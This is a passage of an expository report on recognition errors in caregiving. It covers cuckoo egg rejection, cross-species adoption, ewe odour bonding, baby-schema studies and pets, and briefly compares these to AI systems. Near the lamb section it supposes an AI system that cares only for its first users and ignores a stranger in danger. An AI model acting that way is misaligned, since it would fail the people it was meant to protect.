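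Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, calculated how many eggs reed warblers lose by trying to reject cuckoo eggs that resemble their own. In a parasitised nest, a warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, so the cuckoo stays and the warbler's whole brood dies. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. If the nest has no cuckoo egg, a warbler that mistakenly tries to reject one loses an average of 1.2 of its four eggs.

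| | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Try to reject | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 | (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 |

So *B* is 1.75, *e* is 0.3 and *C* is 1.2, and rejecting is worthwhile once cuckoos parasitize about 17% of nests. The published figure is 19%, apparently because Davies's summary rounds 3.64 to 3.6. The threshold is higher than in the invented example because trying to reject saves less and loses more.

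Cuckoos laid in 22% of the reed warbler nests at the study site in 1985, in 9% in 1986, and in about 6% across Britain. These rates are mostly below the threshold. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs, and accepting this many false positives is roughly optimal according to the calculation.

When parasites are rare, even a very accurate test for foreign eggs can do more harm than good. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, calculated that if cuckoos lay in 1% of nests, a warbler should accept every egg unless it wrongly rejects an egg in fewer than about one in 190 nests without a cuckoo egg. She uses a lower *B* (about 0.5) than Davies does because she assumes that a warbler trying to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg succeeds only 19% of the time.

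Reed warblers seem to adjust their defences to the risk of parasitism. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies thinks this change was too fast to be genetic. The University of Cambridge later reported that the warblers' defences had continued to weaken as cuckoos declined.

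It is less clear how the birds judge the risk. A stuffed cuckoo on the nest led Wicken Fen warblers to reject 56% of well-matched model eggs. Lindholm ran a similar test with poorly matched eggs at two sites with almost no parasitism and found no effect, even at the site where she also played hours of recorded cuckoo calls. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue*, a later field study, concluded that hosts in natural conditions respond to how well the egg matches rather than to having seen a cuckoo.

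Lindholm also found that a bird may recognise a foreign egg and keep it anyway. At the sites with almost no parasitism, she saw warblers peck hard at a solid model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and some of them later tolerated it. At one of these sites, warblers were more likely to reject a real warbler egg that she had painted brown than the model. They evidently saw that the model was odd, but it was harder to break than a real egg. An animal that cares for the wrong target may therefore still be able to tell the difference.

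### What faking adds to the problem

A goldfish's mouth resembles a nestling's by accident, and the resemblance doesn't get closer when a cardinal is fooled by it. But when a cuckoo egg fools a warbler, it produces another cuckoo, whose daughters tend to lay similar eggs. The cue therefore becomes less reliable the more the host depends on it. If the host judges the same cue more strictly, it accepts fewer cuckoo eggs (false positives) but rejects more of its own (false negatives).

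Cues can also fail without being faked. Dunnocks raise cuckoos from eggs that look nothing like their own, and because dunnocks don't check, the cuckoo has not had to mimic their eggs. Davies considers two explanations: dunnocks may not have had enough time to evolve a defence, or accepting the eggs may be the better policy given the downsides of rejection. North American birds that only recently encountered the brown-headed cowbird, another brood parasite, reject its eggs less than long-standing hosts do. This supports the first explanation, at least for cowbirds.

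The comparison with AI holds only where something gains from being cared for and can change its signals to get more care. This includes a person who wants something from a chatbot, but not a puppy in a photograph. The person can reword a plea until it works within minutes, whereas a cuckoo's signals change over thousands of generations.

### Why learning to recognise chicks can backfire

Some hosts reject eggs with slightly wrong speckles, yet feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. In 1993 Arnon Lotem, an Israeli zoologist, proposed an explanation. Hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch includes a cuckoo egg, the host will wrongly accept similar eggs in future, but it will also keep accepting its own because it saw several of them. By the time a host could learn what its chicks look like, however, the cuckoo is the only chick left in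 the nest. A host that learned from this brood would recognize only cuckoo chicks as its own and reject its real chicks for the rest of its life.

A simplified calculation shows how bad this is. Compare a parent that learns from its first brood with one that feeds any chick in its nest. Let *V* be the value of a brood of its own, and *b* the value of the time and energy it saves by abandoning a cuckoo chick. The learner does better in a later brood only if its first was clean and the later one is parasitised, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*. It does worse only if the first was parasitised and the later one is clean, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). Its average advantage in each later brood is therefore

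$$p(1-p)(b - V)$$

The chance of parasitism affects how much a host gains or loses by learning, but not whether it gains or loses. Learning benefits the host only if getting rid of a cuckoo chick is worth more than raising a whole brood. That is unlikely, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the current brood, so getting rid of it only saves the parent's effort for another attempt.

Lotem's argument also predicts that learning to recognize chicks should work when parasites grow up alongside the host's own chicks, because a parent whose first brood is parasitized would learn to accept both. African *Vidua* finches are parasites of this kind. Their chicks closely match the mouth markings of the host's chicks, which suggests that hosts check these markings.

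Grim doubts that the argument explains much. In *Ejecting chick cheats* (2011), he points out that it applies only to learned recognition, since a bird that recognises its chicks innately can't learn to recognise the wrong ones. First-time breeders of many host species already reject foreign eggs, which suggests that they don't depend on learning from their first clutch. He also thinks that chick rejection seemed rare partly because few researchers had followed cuckoo chicks until they left the nest. He suggests that it might also be uncommon because hosts that are good at rejecting eggs seldom meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising one.

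Lotem's argument is still a sound warning about learning from examples that a parasite has selected. But it does not rule out recognising chicks in other ways, as several birds do.

### Defences that are harder to beat

Gerygones are small Australian warblers that accept cuckoo eggs, as Grim's explanation would predict. Two research teams filmed them picking up live cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throwing them out of the nest. One team also saw gerygones throw out their own chicks by mistake, while the other saw no mistakes but had data from only a few nests. In New Caledonia, where another bronze-cuckoo lays in gerygone nests, the cuckoo chicks have come to look like the host's. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* found that the cuckoo chicks match the host's chicks in several visual features, including tufts of white down.

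In 2003 Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported that another Australian bird, the superb fairy-wren, sometimes deserts a nest with a lone cuckoo chick in it, and that the structure of the chick's begging call affects whether it does. Fairy-wrens are less likely to reject chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose calls resemble those of their own chicks, than chicks of the shining bronze-cuckoo, whose calls do not.

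Later research found that fairy-wren mothers teach their chicks a call before the chicks hatch. The popular science site Hayadan describes it as a password that differs from nest to nest. When the researchers swapped eggs between nests, the chicks used the foster mother's password, so they must have learned it inside the egg. A cuckoo hatches earlier and has less time to learn it. This avoids Lotem's problem because the mother gives her chicks the cue herself, rather than learning what they are like from whatever she finds in the nest.

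Hayadan adds that a cuckoo without the password gets no food and soon dies. That is too strong, since the fairy-wren is the usual host of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which could hardly survive if the password always worked. The cuckoo's calls are also flexible. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos from fairy-wren nests to those of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill. The chicks' calls were fairy-wren-like at first, but over the following days they came to closely match those of thornbill chicks.

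Some reed warblers can defend themselves without recognising the cuckoo, and the cuckoo probably cannot beat this defence. Reed warbler chicks leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, whereas a cuckoo stays for about 18. Grim suspected that some parents stop feeding a brood that takes too long. To test this, he swapped broods of different ages between nests in the Czech Republic, so that some pairs had to care for warbler chicks for several days longer than normal.

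Parents deserted 6 of the 27 prolonged broods and none of the 78 others. Among the prolonged broods, they deserted 3 of the 14 with one chick and 3 of the 13 with four. Four chicks need far more food than one, so exhaustion was not the reason. Warblers in the same area deserted real cuckoo chicks at a similar rate (9 of 57).

A cuckoo could get around this rule only by growing up faster, and Grim argues that cuckoos in reed warbler nests already grow as fast as their hosts can feed them. The rule avoids the usual trade-off, at least in ordinary conditions, because warblers abandon some cuckoos without losing any of their own young. But in the 27 prolonged broods in Grim's experiment, parents abandoned chicks of their own species because those chicks needed care for longer than usual.

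## Why some animals raise the young of another species

Animals occasionally raise the young of a species that, unlike the cuckoo, never evolved to exploit them. Most adoption happens within a species, and biologists developed their explanations for those cases. In 1982 Marianne Riedman, who studied elephant seals in California, reviewed adoption and other help that mammals and birds give to young that are not their own. *Adopting adoption* (Avital, Jablonka and Lachmann, 1998) cites her review and a later paper for reports of adoption in more than 120 mammal species and 150 bird species. The puzzle is why an animal would spend food and effort on offspring that don't carry its genes.

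### Mistake, readiness, practice or profit

The simplest explanation is that the parent can't tell a stranger from its own young. This probably accounts for some adoptions. But Avital and colleagues point out that parents in some species adopt after they have learned to recognise their own young, and that successful breeders often take in extra young.

Hormones may matter more than recognition. A female who has just given birth is ready to care for an infant, and if hers is missing, she may care for another. According to Gizmodo, the biologist George C. Williams called this "misplaced reproductive function". Elephant seals fit the idea well. Storms, high tides and passing males separate many pups from their mothers on crowded breeding beaches. The most common kind of foster mother is a female who has lost her own pup and takes in a single orphan.

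Riedman also suggested that females who had never given birth gained practice by caring for an infant, which would make them better mothers later. Most elephant seal foster mothers are young and inexperienced, as this predicts. But inexperienced mothers may also make more mistakes, so their youth supports the mistaken-identity explanation too.

Some adopters seem to profit more directly. When geese or ducks have extra chicks in their brood, a predator may be less likely to take one of their own. Australian white-winged choughs kidnap youngsters from other groups, and the captives later become helpers in their new group. Emperor penguins without chicks sometimes kidnap too, but apparently gain nothing from it.

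Some of these explanations can be true together. Recognition errors and hormones may explain why a particular animal adopts, while practice at parenting and other benefits to the adopter may explain why natural selection hasn't removed the tendency.

Avital and colleagues add that adoption could spread without any benefit, if young animals learn a tolerant style of parenting from whoever raises them. Let *u* be the share of parents with that style, *p* the chance that a youngster picks it up from them, and *Q* the chance that a tolerant parent takes in a stray when it meets one. If adopting costs nothing, the share in the next generation is

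$$u' = up + upQ(1-u)$$

The first term counts the tolerant parents' own young who learn the style, and the second counts young they have taken in from other parents. While the style is rare, it spreads if *p*(1 + *Q*) is greater than 1. For the style to spread, more than half of the young that tolerant parents raise must learn it if those parents take in every stray they meet, and more than 80% must learn it if they take in one stray in four.

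Few of these benefits apply when the adoptee belongs to another species. The adopter isn't passing on its genes by helping a relative, and the adoptee can't spread a parenting style in the adopter's population because it won't breed there. The adoptee might still distract a predator or give a new mother some practice, but a mistake or a readiness to care seems a more likely explanation for the adoption.

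### How far a distress cry reaches

In *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant distress vocalizations of diverse mammalian species* (2014), Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede tested how different an infant can be from a fawn and still draw a deer's attention. They played mule deer and white-tailed deer mothers the recorded cries of infant marmots, sea lions, fur seals, domestic cats, silver-haired bats, humans and other mammals.

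Deer respond to the cries of their own species' young when the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, is within a certain range. Some of the foreign cries were already in that range, and the researchers altered others to fit it. The mothers approached the loudspeaker when the cry was in range, even though it came from a very different animal.

They did not approach when they heard predators, or control sounds with the same fundamental frequency as the cries but a different structure. They were therefore not just investigating any strange noise. To attract them, a sound needed the structure of an infant's cry as well as the right pitch.

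Infant cries have a similar structure across mammals, including humans, so a deer that responds to the cries of fawns will also respond to those of a seal pup. Deer don't meet seal pups in the wild, so natural selection could not correct this error. Some infants' cries get no response because of their pitch, but this is a weak safeguard, since changing the pitch of a recording was enough to make deer respond.

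The experiment measured only whether the mothers approached, which is at most the beginning of care. Lingle and Riede did not report offering the deer a live seal pup to nurse or defend. Lorenz's duck might rescue a strange duckling and then kill it, so we shouldn't assume that a deer that approached a pup would also care for it. The experiment also tested only mothers, so it doesn't show that the cries would attract deer at other stages of life.

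### Two adoptions in the wild

Observers have occasionally seen animals care for another species' young for months or years. *Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys* (Izar, Verderane and colleagues, 2006) describes an infant marmoset that appeared in a group of capuchins in Brazil in March 2004. It was at most two months old and clinging to an adult female. Capuchins grow to roughly nine times the weight of marmosets and belong to a different genus, the level of classification above species.

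The female nursed and carried the marmoset until about July, when another female took over. By then the first female had probably been pregnant for a few weeks. In January 2005 the researchers compared the marmoset with a capuchin of about the same age and found that the two received similar amounts of maternal care. The second foster mother fetched the marmoset when the group gave alarm calls, and young capuchins played more gently with it because of its size.

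The marmoset sometimes gave distinctive calls for many minutes while the capuchins cracked nuts, and they showed no obvious reaction. It couldn't leap as far as they could and sometimes fell behind. It disappeared after 14 months with the group, when it was almost an adult.

Hormones from a recent birth do not easily explain why the second foster mother cared for the marmoset. Her youngest living offspring was about three years old, and as far as the researchers knew, she was not producing milk, though she might have lost a younger infant without their knowing. People also regularly put out food for the group, which may have made the marmoset easier to look after and more likely to survive.

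The other case is a first-time bottlenose dolphin mother at Rangiroa Atoll in French Polynesia. *New paper on cross-genus adoptions in delphinids* (Carzon, 2019) reports that she adopted what appeared to be a melon-headed whale, a dolphin of another genus, while already raising a calf that was presumably her own. *Bottlenose Dolphin Adopts Whale Calf of Another Species* (Akst, 2019) reports that the mother's own calf was seven months old in April 2015 and that a diver had seen her with both calves the previous November. Her own calf would have been about two months old then, so the adoption probably began soon after that calf's birth.

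Kirsty MacLeod, a behavioural ecologist who was not involved in the research, said the orphan probably arrived when the mother was especially ready to form a bond (Tennenhouse, 2019). The two stayed together for nearly three years, and observers twice saw the mother nursing him.

Carzon and her colleagues think it unlikely that the mother adopted him for practice, since she was already raising her own calf. They suggest that her inexperience and personality contributed. She was known for tolerating scuba divers, and the same temperament may have led her to tolerate the orphan. His persistence probably mattered too. He repeatedly pushed her own calf out of its place under her belly. That calf disappeared at about 18 months for unknown reasons, so it isn't clear that the adoption harmed it.

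Single cases like these can show that a wild animal is able to care for an infant of another species. They can also challenge general claims, such as that only females who have lost their young adopt. But they can't show how often an animal would accept a foreign infant, because observers are much more likely to notice and publish an adoption than a rejection. Capuchins in other regions eat small monkeys, including a close relative of the marmoset. These cases also can't identify which cue prompted the care, because nobody varied the infant's voice, size or behaviour. Izar and colleagues say they can't draw strong conclusions from their case.

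What looks like adoption can be abduction. The Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* describes camera footage of capuchins carrying four infant howler monkeys. One young male was the carrier in nearly every case, sometimes for days at a time. The researchers first considered adoption but later concluded that the capuchins were abducting the infants. A male can't nurse an infant, so carrying one for days may look like care while keeping it from the milk it needs.

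### How a ewe learns which lamb is hers

Sheep avoid most such mistakes by learning the smell of their own lambs. Lambs can walk soon after birth, so a ewe can't identify her young by where they are, as a nesting bird can. *Amniotic fluid is important for the maintenance of maternal responsiveness* (Poindron, Otal and colleagues, 2010) describes two steps. A ewe giving birth is interested in any newborn lamb. While she licks the one in front of her, she learns its individual smell, usually in under two hours. After that she lets only this lamb suckle and rejects others, often by butting them. If someone removes the lamb before she can interact with it, her readiness to care fades within hours.

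Dwyer (2013), in *Maternal behaviour and lamb survival*, sets out the hormonal steps:

1. Late in pregnancy, high levels of oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, increase the number of receptors for the hormone oxytocin in the ewe's brain.
2. During birth, the lamb stretches the birth canal. This triggers a reflex through the spinal cord that makes the brain release oxytocin.
3. Oxytocin raises the levels of noradrenaline and other signalling chemicals in the olfactory bulb, where the brain begins to process smells.
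4. Cues from the lamb, especially the amniotic fluid on its coat, then prompt the ewe to lick it, bleat softly and let it suckle.

Kendrick and Keverne (1991), in *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, tested the effects of oestrogen and mechanical stimulation of the birth canal in ewes without ovaries. Oestrogen alone did not make the ewes more maternal or less aggressive toward lambs. Oestrogen-treated ewes that had given birth before did respond maternally after five minutes of stimulation.

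Birth also changes how the ewe reacts to amniotic fluid. Its smell repels her during pregnancy but strongly attracts her around the time of birth. She is drawn to fluid from any lamb, but not from other species. She is therefore responding to a general cue at this stage, although a narrower one than the distress cries that attracted the deer.

Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved*, review how a ewe learns a particular lamb's smell. Researchers recorded from cells in the olfactory bulbs of awake ewes. During pregnancy, the cells responded to the smell of food but not of lambs. After birth, many more responded to the smell of lambs, and a few responded most strongly to the ewe's own lamb. Noradrenaline seems to help form the memory. When researchers blocked its action in the olfactory bulb, fewer ewes learned their lamb's smell, but the ewes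 still cared for their lambs.

Ewes that can't smell will nurse any lamb. The same happens if, during the first eight hours after birth, researchers numb certain parts of the amygdala, a brain region that receives signals from the olfactory bulb. Recognition therefore restricts which lambs a ewe will nurse, rather than making her willing to nurse.

Even with a normal sense of smell, some ewes don't reject strange lambs. *Mother-young bonding in prolific D'man and Romanov sheep* reports on 27 ewes tested a day after they gave birth. All accepted their own lambs, but only 21 rejected a strange one.

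Poindron and colleagues tried to make experienced ewes less selective by limiting their access to amniotic fluid. They washed some newborn lambs, put others in wire cages inside the mother's pen, and did both to a third group. Four hours later they tested each ewe with her own lamb and two strange ones. Washing or caging alone did not significantly change how many ewes accepted their own lamb, but when the researchers did both, 7 of 15 ewes rejected their own lamb, compared with none of the 10 in the control group.

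Among the ewes that still accepted their own lamb after both treatments, only 38% rejected both unfamiliar lambs, about half the rate in the other groups. With so few ewes left to test, that difference could be due to chance. The ewes did treat washed strangers somewhat better than the control ewes did, which suggests that amniotic fluid carries some of the lamb's individual smell. But the fluid also encourages a ewe to care for a lamb at all, so removing it to help her accept strangers may cause her to reject her own lamb.

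### How farmers get a ewe to accept an orphan

Ewes are selective about which lambs they accept, so a farmer who wants a ewe whose lamb has died to raise an orphan can make the orphan smell like her own lamb. In *Fostering lambs by odor transfer*, Price, Dunn and colleagues dressed the newborn lambs of 37 ewes in cloth body suits. Two or three days later they replaced one lamb from each ewe with an unfamiliar lamb. Of the 31 ewes whose new lamb wore the missing lamb's suit, 26 adopted it. All six ewes whose new lamb kept its own suit rejected it.

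Only 10 of the 26 ewes accepted the unfamiliar lamb immediately, but 22 were showing signs of acceptance within 36 hours. Oregon State University Extension's *How to get ewes to adopt orphan lambs* gives instructions for the method. The lambs wear their jackets for 24 hours. The farmer then separates them from the ewe for three hours so that they get hungry, swaps the jackets, and leaves them on for another 48 hours.

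Other ways of transferring the smell also work. Alexander, Stevens and Bradley (1989), in *Fostering in sheep*, used soft paraffin, diluted detergent or a hessian coat, and succeeded in 80–93% of cases. The familiar smell can also be artificial. Price, Dally and colleagues (1998), in *Manipulating odor cues facilitates add-on fostering in sheep*, gave the ewe's own lamb and the stranger a common smell by putting neatsfoot oil, a leather conditioner, on both soon after birth.

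Copying a lamb's natural smell is much harder. Keller and Lévy describe a project that identified 133 volatile compounds in lambs' wool and mixed synthetic versions to match the smell of particular lambs. Ewes rejected unfamiliar lambs wearing jackets sprayed with these mixtures, so the mixtures evidently lacked something that a used jacket carries.

Farmers can also try to make the ewe ready to bond again, rather than using the jacket to pass a strange lamb off as her own. Pettifor's *A Biological Trick for Fostering Lambs and Kids* recommends stimulating her birth canal, which imitates part of giving birth.

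### General cues and bonds with individuals

The deer's response to cries and the ewe's bond with her lamb lead to different errors:

| | Care triggered by a general cue | Care tied to an individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it can begin | whenever the carer meets the cue | during a short period, such as the hours after birth |
| False positive | a stranger that gives the cue, such as a seal pup that sounds like a fawn | a stranger that is present during that period, or later carries the familiar smell |
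| False negative | the carer's own young when they give no cue, such as the hen's silent chick under glass | the carer's own young if she fails to bond with them, such as a washed and caged lamb |

A carer that responds to a general cue can make a new mistake at each encounter, but the mistake may be brief. A deer that runs to a loudspeaker, for example, can leave. A bond makes mistakes less likely in most later encounters, but it depends heavily on who is present when it forms. If another newborn takes the lamb's place while the bond is forming, the ewe may raise it and reject her own lamb when it returns. Lotem makes a similar argument about host birds that learn what their chicks look like from a nest containing only a cuckoo.

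Real animals don't rely entirely on one method. A ewe must be attracted to newborn lambs in general to get close enough to learn the smell of one. The dolphin may have had a similar period of readiness after birth, but bonded with a second calf that was present then.

What counts as an error also depends on whom the care is meant for. When a ewe drives away a hungry orphan, this is not a false negative, because selection favored ewes that care for their own lambs. But if a developer wanted an AI system to protect all people, it would be a false negative for the system to ignore a stranger in danger because it had bonded only with its first users. Bonding would make the system less likely to mistake a puppy or a pleading chatbot for a person in need, but it would also exclude almost everyone the system was meant to protect. The system would have to learn a category that includes people it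 has never met, which a ewe doesn't need to do once she knows her lamb.

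## How people came to care for pets, dolls and robots

A ewe relies on smell to decide which lamb may suckle. People can also reason about whom they are helping. A dog's owner knows the dog is not a child, and a child usually knows a doll can't be hungry. If this knowledge controlled care, people would make few of the mistakes that birds and sheep make. Most of the research measures what people feel or say about a face, a story or a video, which is weaker evidence than what they do.

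### What a baby's face does to adults

Lorenz claimed that infant features trigger nurturing, but no one ran a controlled test of this on real babies' faces until 2009. Earlier researchers used line drawings or compared photographs of different babies, who also differ in hair, eye colour and many other features.

Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants' faces. They measured 40 infants to find the normal range of six features: face width, forehead height, eye size, nose length, nose width and mouth width. They then made two new versions of 17 of the photographs, which gave them 51 faces including the originals. One version had a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and the other had the opposite. They kept each feature within two standard deviations of the average so that every face still looked like it could be a real baby's.

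Students saw each face for four seconds and rated it from 1 to 5. One group of 62 rated how cute the infant was, and another group of 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it. The more babyish the face, the higher both ratings were. Glocker and colleagues give test statistics but no standardised effect sizes. For the wish to care, these can be worked out from the *t* value of each comparison and the number of raters *n*:

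$$d_z = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is the average difference between two versions of a face, divided by how much that difference varies from one rater to the next.

| Comparison (wish to care) | Women (25) | Men (19) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More babyish against original | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Original against less babyish | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| More babyish against less babyish | 1.36 | 1.10 |

These are large effects, apart from the men's 0.18, which could easily be chance. If the differences follow a bell curve, a value of 1.36 means about nine women in ten would rather care for the more babyish version. But *d*<sub>z</sub> measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong, so a small preference that nearly everyone shares also produces a large value.

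In both sexes, making a baby look less babyish lowered the wish to care more reliably than making it look more babyish raised it. All 17 infants were helpless humans, so the less babyish faces somewhat weakened the wish to care for infants who needed it. This may also happen outside the laboratory, since Glocker and colleagues cite earlier research in which mothers were more affectionate and playful with more attractive infants.

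The students only rated pictures, and they knew they would see each infant in several versions, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. In a companion study, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues showed the same faces to 16 childless women in a brain scanner. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, was more active when the faces were more babyish. The researchers concluded that this explains "why we feel the urge to care for anything that resembles a baby". That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because the women saw only human babies.

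### Puppies, kittens, teddy bears and cars

Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, applied the same alterations to dogs and cats as well as to people. They asked 32 children aged three to six and 58 adults to rate the faces for cuteness, again from 1 to 5. Across all the ratings, the more babyish versions scored higher, and the effect did not differ significantly between species. The adults' averages look less uniform:

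| Face | More babyish version | Less babyish version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human infant | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Puppy | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Kitten | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Adult human | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Adult dog | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Adult cat | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Altering the face changed the scores of human infants much more than those of puppies or kittens. But even the less babyish puppies scored higher than the more babyish infants. Something other than facial proportions must be making the puppies appealing, perhaps their fur or people's existing feelings about dogs. Borgi and colleagues accept that infantile features only partly explain the appeal of animals.

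In a separate experiment, 50 young children looked longer at the more babyish of two versions of a face, whatever the species, although the preference was clear only for adult faces. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* suggests that people process babyishness similarly across species. It reports that seeing a run of similarly babyish faces shifts how people judge babyishness, even in the faces of another species, an effect called perceptual adaptation.

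Archer and Monton asked 163 people to rate how attractive they found faces, from 1 to 7. Puppies averaged 5.66, human infants 5.64 and kittens 5.41. Teddy bears with infant features averaged 4.24, against 3.93 for bears without them. That difference came entirely from one of the two pairs of bears. The study used only two photographs of each kind, and three-quarters of the raters owned a dog or a cat, so it can't establish that people in general find puppies as attractive as babies.

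*Isn't It Cute*, a study of product design, altered car fronts to fit the baby schema, including by enlarging the headlights. Its 57 participants responded more warmly to the altered cars, both in their ratings and in their facial muscle activity, though presumably without wanting to look after them.

### A child, an adult, a puppy and a dog

*Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?* (Levin, Arluke and Irvine, 2017) tested whether people respond to a victim's species or to its vulnerability, which photographs of calm faces can't show. The study gave 256 American undergraduates a made-up news report about a brutal beating. Each student read one of four versions, in which the victim was a one-year-old child, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog, according to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*. The students then rated how strongly they felt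 various emotions toward the victim.

The child drew the most empathy and the adult human the least. The puppy and the grown dog came in between and did not differ significantly from each other. Species had no significant effect on empathy when averaged over ages.

This comes close to the four cases at the start of the report, with the child as the helpless human and the puppy as the helpless-looking non-human. The grown dog seems to belong with the puppy, because ABA Journal quotes Levin as saying that full-grown dogs "are just seen as larger puppies", while people think adult humans can protect themselves.

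In the rough model used there, the child scores *a* for being human plus *b* for looking helpless, each dog scores *b*, and the adult human *a*. The average for humans equals the average for dogs when

$$\frac{(a+b)+a}{2} = \frac{b+b}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = \frac{b}{2}$$

The child then scores 1.5*b*, the dogs *b* and the adult 0.5*b*, the same order as in the students' ratings. In this model being human counts half as much as looking helpless, so the lack of an overall species effect does not mean that the students ignored species.

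The adult in the news report had just been brutally beaten, yet the students felt less empathy for that person than for a dog in the same position. The students were therefore not just overlooking someone who was healthy and coping.

But the questionnaire may have favoured the vulnerable victims. Its empathy score combined six feelings, including "tender", "softhearted", "warm" and "sympathetic". Lishner, Batson and Huss had found that tenderness depends on vulnerability, while sympathy depends on present need. A scale with more feelings like sympathy might have narrowed the gap in empathy between the adult and the dogs. Levin also suggested that people have become desensitised to violence, in which case an assault on an adult would seem more ordinary than one on a puppy.

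The pattern also varies between people. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Humans And Empathy For Animals Compared* describes three experiments on empathy for abuse victims who needed medical attention. In the first, women felt more empathy for animals than for humans, while men tended to feel more for humans. In the second, women felt equal empathy for a child and a puppy.

Each student in the study by Levin and colleagues read about only one victim, so none of them chose a dog over a person. The higher ratings for the dog show that students who read about it were more moved than students who read about the adult, but they don't show whom either group would have saved.

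### Do pets exploit their owners?

People feel for dogs and cats, and also house and feed them for years, often at considerable expense. Archer (1997) argued in *Why do people love their pets?* that they do this because pets manipulate responses that evolved for human relationships, mainly the one between parent and child.

He put it more bluntly in a newspaper article, *Reigning cats and dogs* (1997). When two species live closely together, both may benefit, or one may benefit while the other is either unaffected or harmed. Archer put pets in the last group, as "the cuckoos in our nests". He thought a small beetle that lives in ant colonies was an even better comparison. Ants recognise one another by a limited set of touches and smells, and the beetle gets food and shelter by mimicking these signals. On this view, dogs and cats similarly get care by triggering human parental responses. Archer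 meant that animals that happened to draw more care left more descendants, not that pets trigger these responses deliberately.

Archer thought that a babyish face only starts the attachment, which then grows through play, the animal's signs of affection, and the owner's habit of treating it as though it understood speech. Owners also value that pets don't seem to judge them. He cites a survey of American vets in which some owners said they would rather lose their spouse than their pet.

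Others think that pets earn their keep. Herzog (2014), in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*, reviews three ways in which they might:

- **Health.** A 1980 study found that heart attack patients with pets were more likely to survive the following year. Later studies linked pets to lower blood pressure and less loneliness, but others found more depression and insomnia among owners, and there is no evidence that owners live longer. Dogs also bite about four and a half million Americans a year.
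- **Attracting a partner.** In one experiment, a handsome man asked 240 women for their phone numbers. He succeeded 30% of the time with a dog beside him and 10% without.
- **Practice at parenting.** Children with pets tend to score higher on empathy, but nobody has shown that keeping pets makes people better parents.

None of this shows that pet owners raise more children, which Archer said supporters of the benefits view would have to show. But he had no evidence for his own view either, which would require that owners raise fewer children or leave their relatives worse off. According to Herzog, no study had examined how living with pets affects reproduction. Archer's argument depends on the plausible assumption that time and money spent on a dog would otherwise have gone to kin, though owners might have spent some of it on other things, such as holidays.

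A weaker version of his argument doesn't need this assumption. Stewart-Williams suggests in *In Case You Missed It…* that people delight in baby animals because psychological mechanisms that evolved for dealing with humans spill over to other species. Such spillover can be harmful, harmless or even useful. An article from Boise State University similarly proposes that people evolved to help raise one another's children, and that a pet can satisfy the same need to nurture while taking less time, money and emotional energy.

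Herzog accepts that people have inborn tendencies of this kind but doubts that they explain much about pets. Pet-keeping varies widely in frequency and form between societies, some of which have no concept of a "pet". In the United States, dog breeds come in and out of fashion much faster than human nature could change. Biology alone doesn't easily explain chimpanzees' behavior either. They presumably also respond to their own infants, yet when wild chimpanzees catch small animals, they tend to play with them so roughly that the animals die. Herzog therefore thinks people mostly learn to keep pets by imitating one another.

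The word "parasite" can also wrongly suggest that a pet defeats its owner's purposes. A dog may well be a false positive in evolutionary terms. But most owners, unlike a reed warbler raising a cuckoo, know what they are raising and want to continue, so their care reaches the target they chose.

### The dog's eyebrows

If dogs evolved to exploit human parenting, they should have features that draw care from people. The best-known candidate is the inner eyebrow movement that gives them "puppy dog eyes". It makes their eyes look larger, and so more like a baby's.

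Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, filmed dogs for two minutes each at four British shelters and recorded how long they waited for a home. Among the 27 dogs in the analysis, those that raised their eyebrows more often left sooner. The fitted curve was

$$\text{days in shelter} = 114 \times n^{-0.515}$$

where *n* is the number of eyebrow raises. It predicts 50 days for a dog with five raises and 35 days for one with ten, so each doubling shortens the wait by about 30%. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer, even though people usually take wagging as a sign of friendliness.

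These results are fragile. Waller and colleagues tested a dozen possible predictors, and say that none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. They also didn't manipulate the dogs' eyebrows, so dogs that raise them often may have attracted adopters in some other way. The movement resembles a sad human expression and exposes more of the white of the eye, so adopters may have been responding to apparent distress or to the extra white rather than to cuteness.

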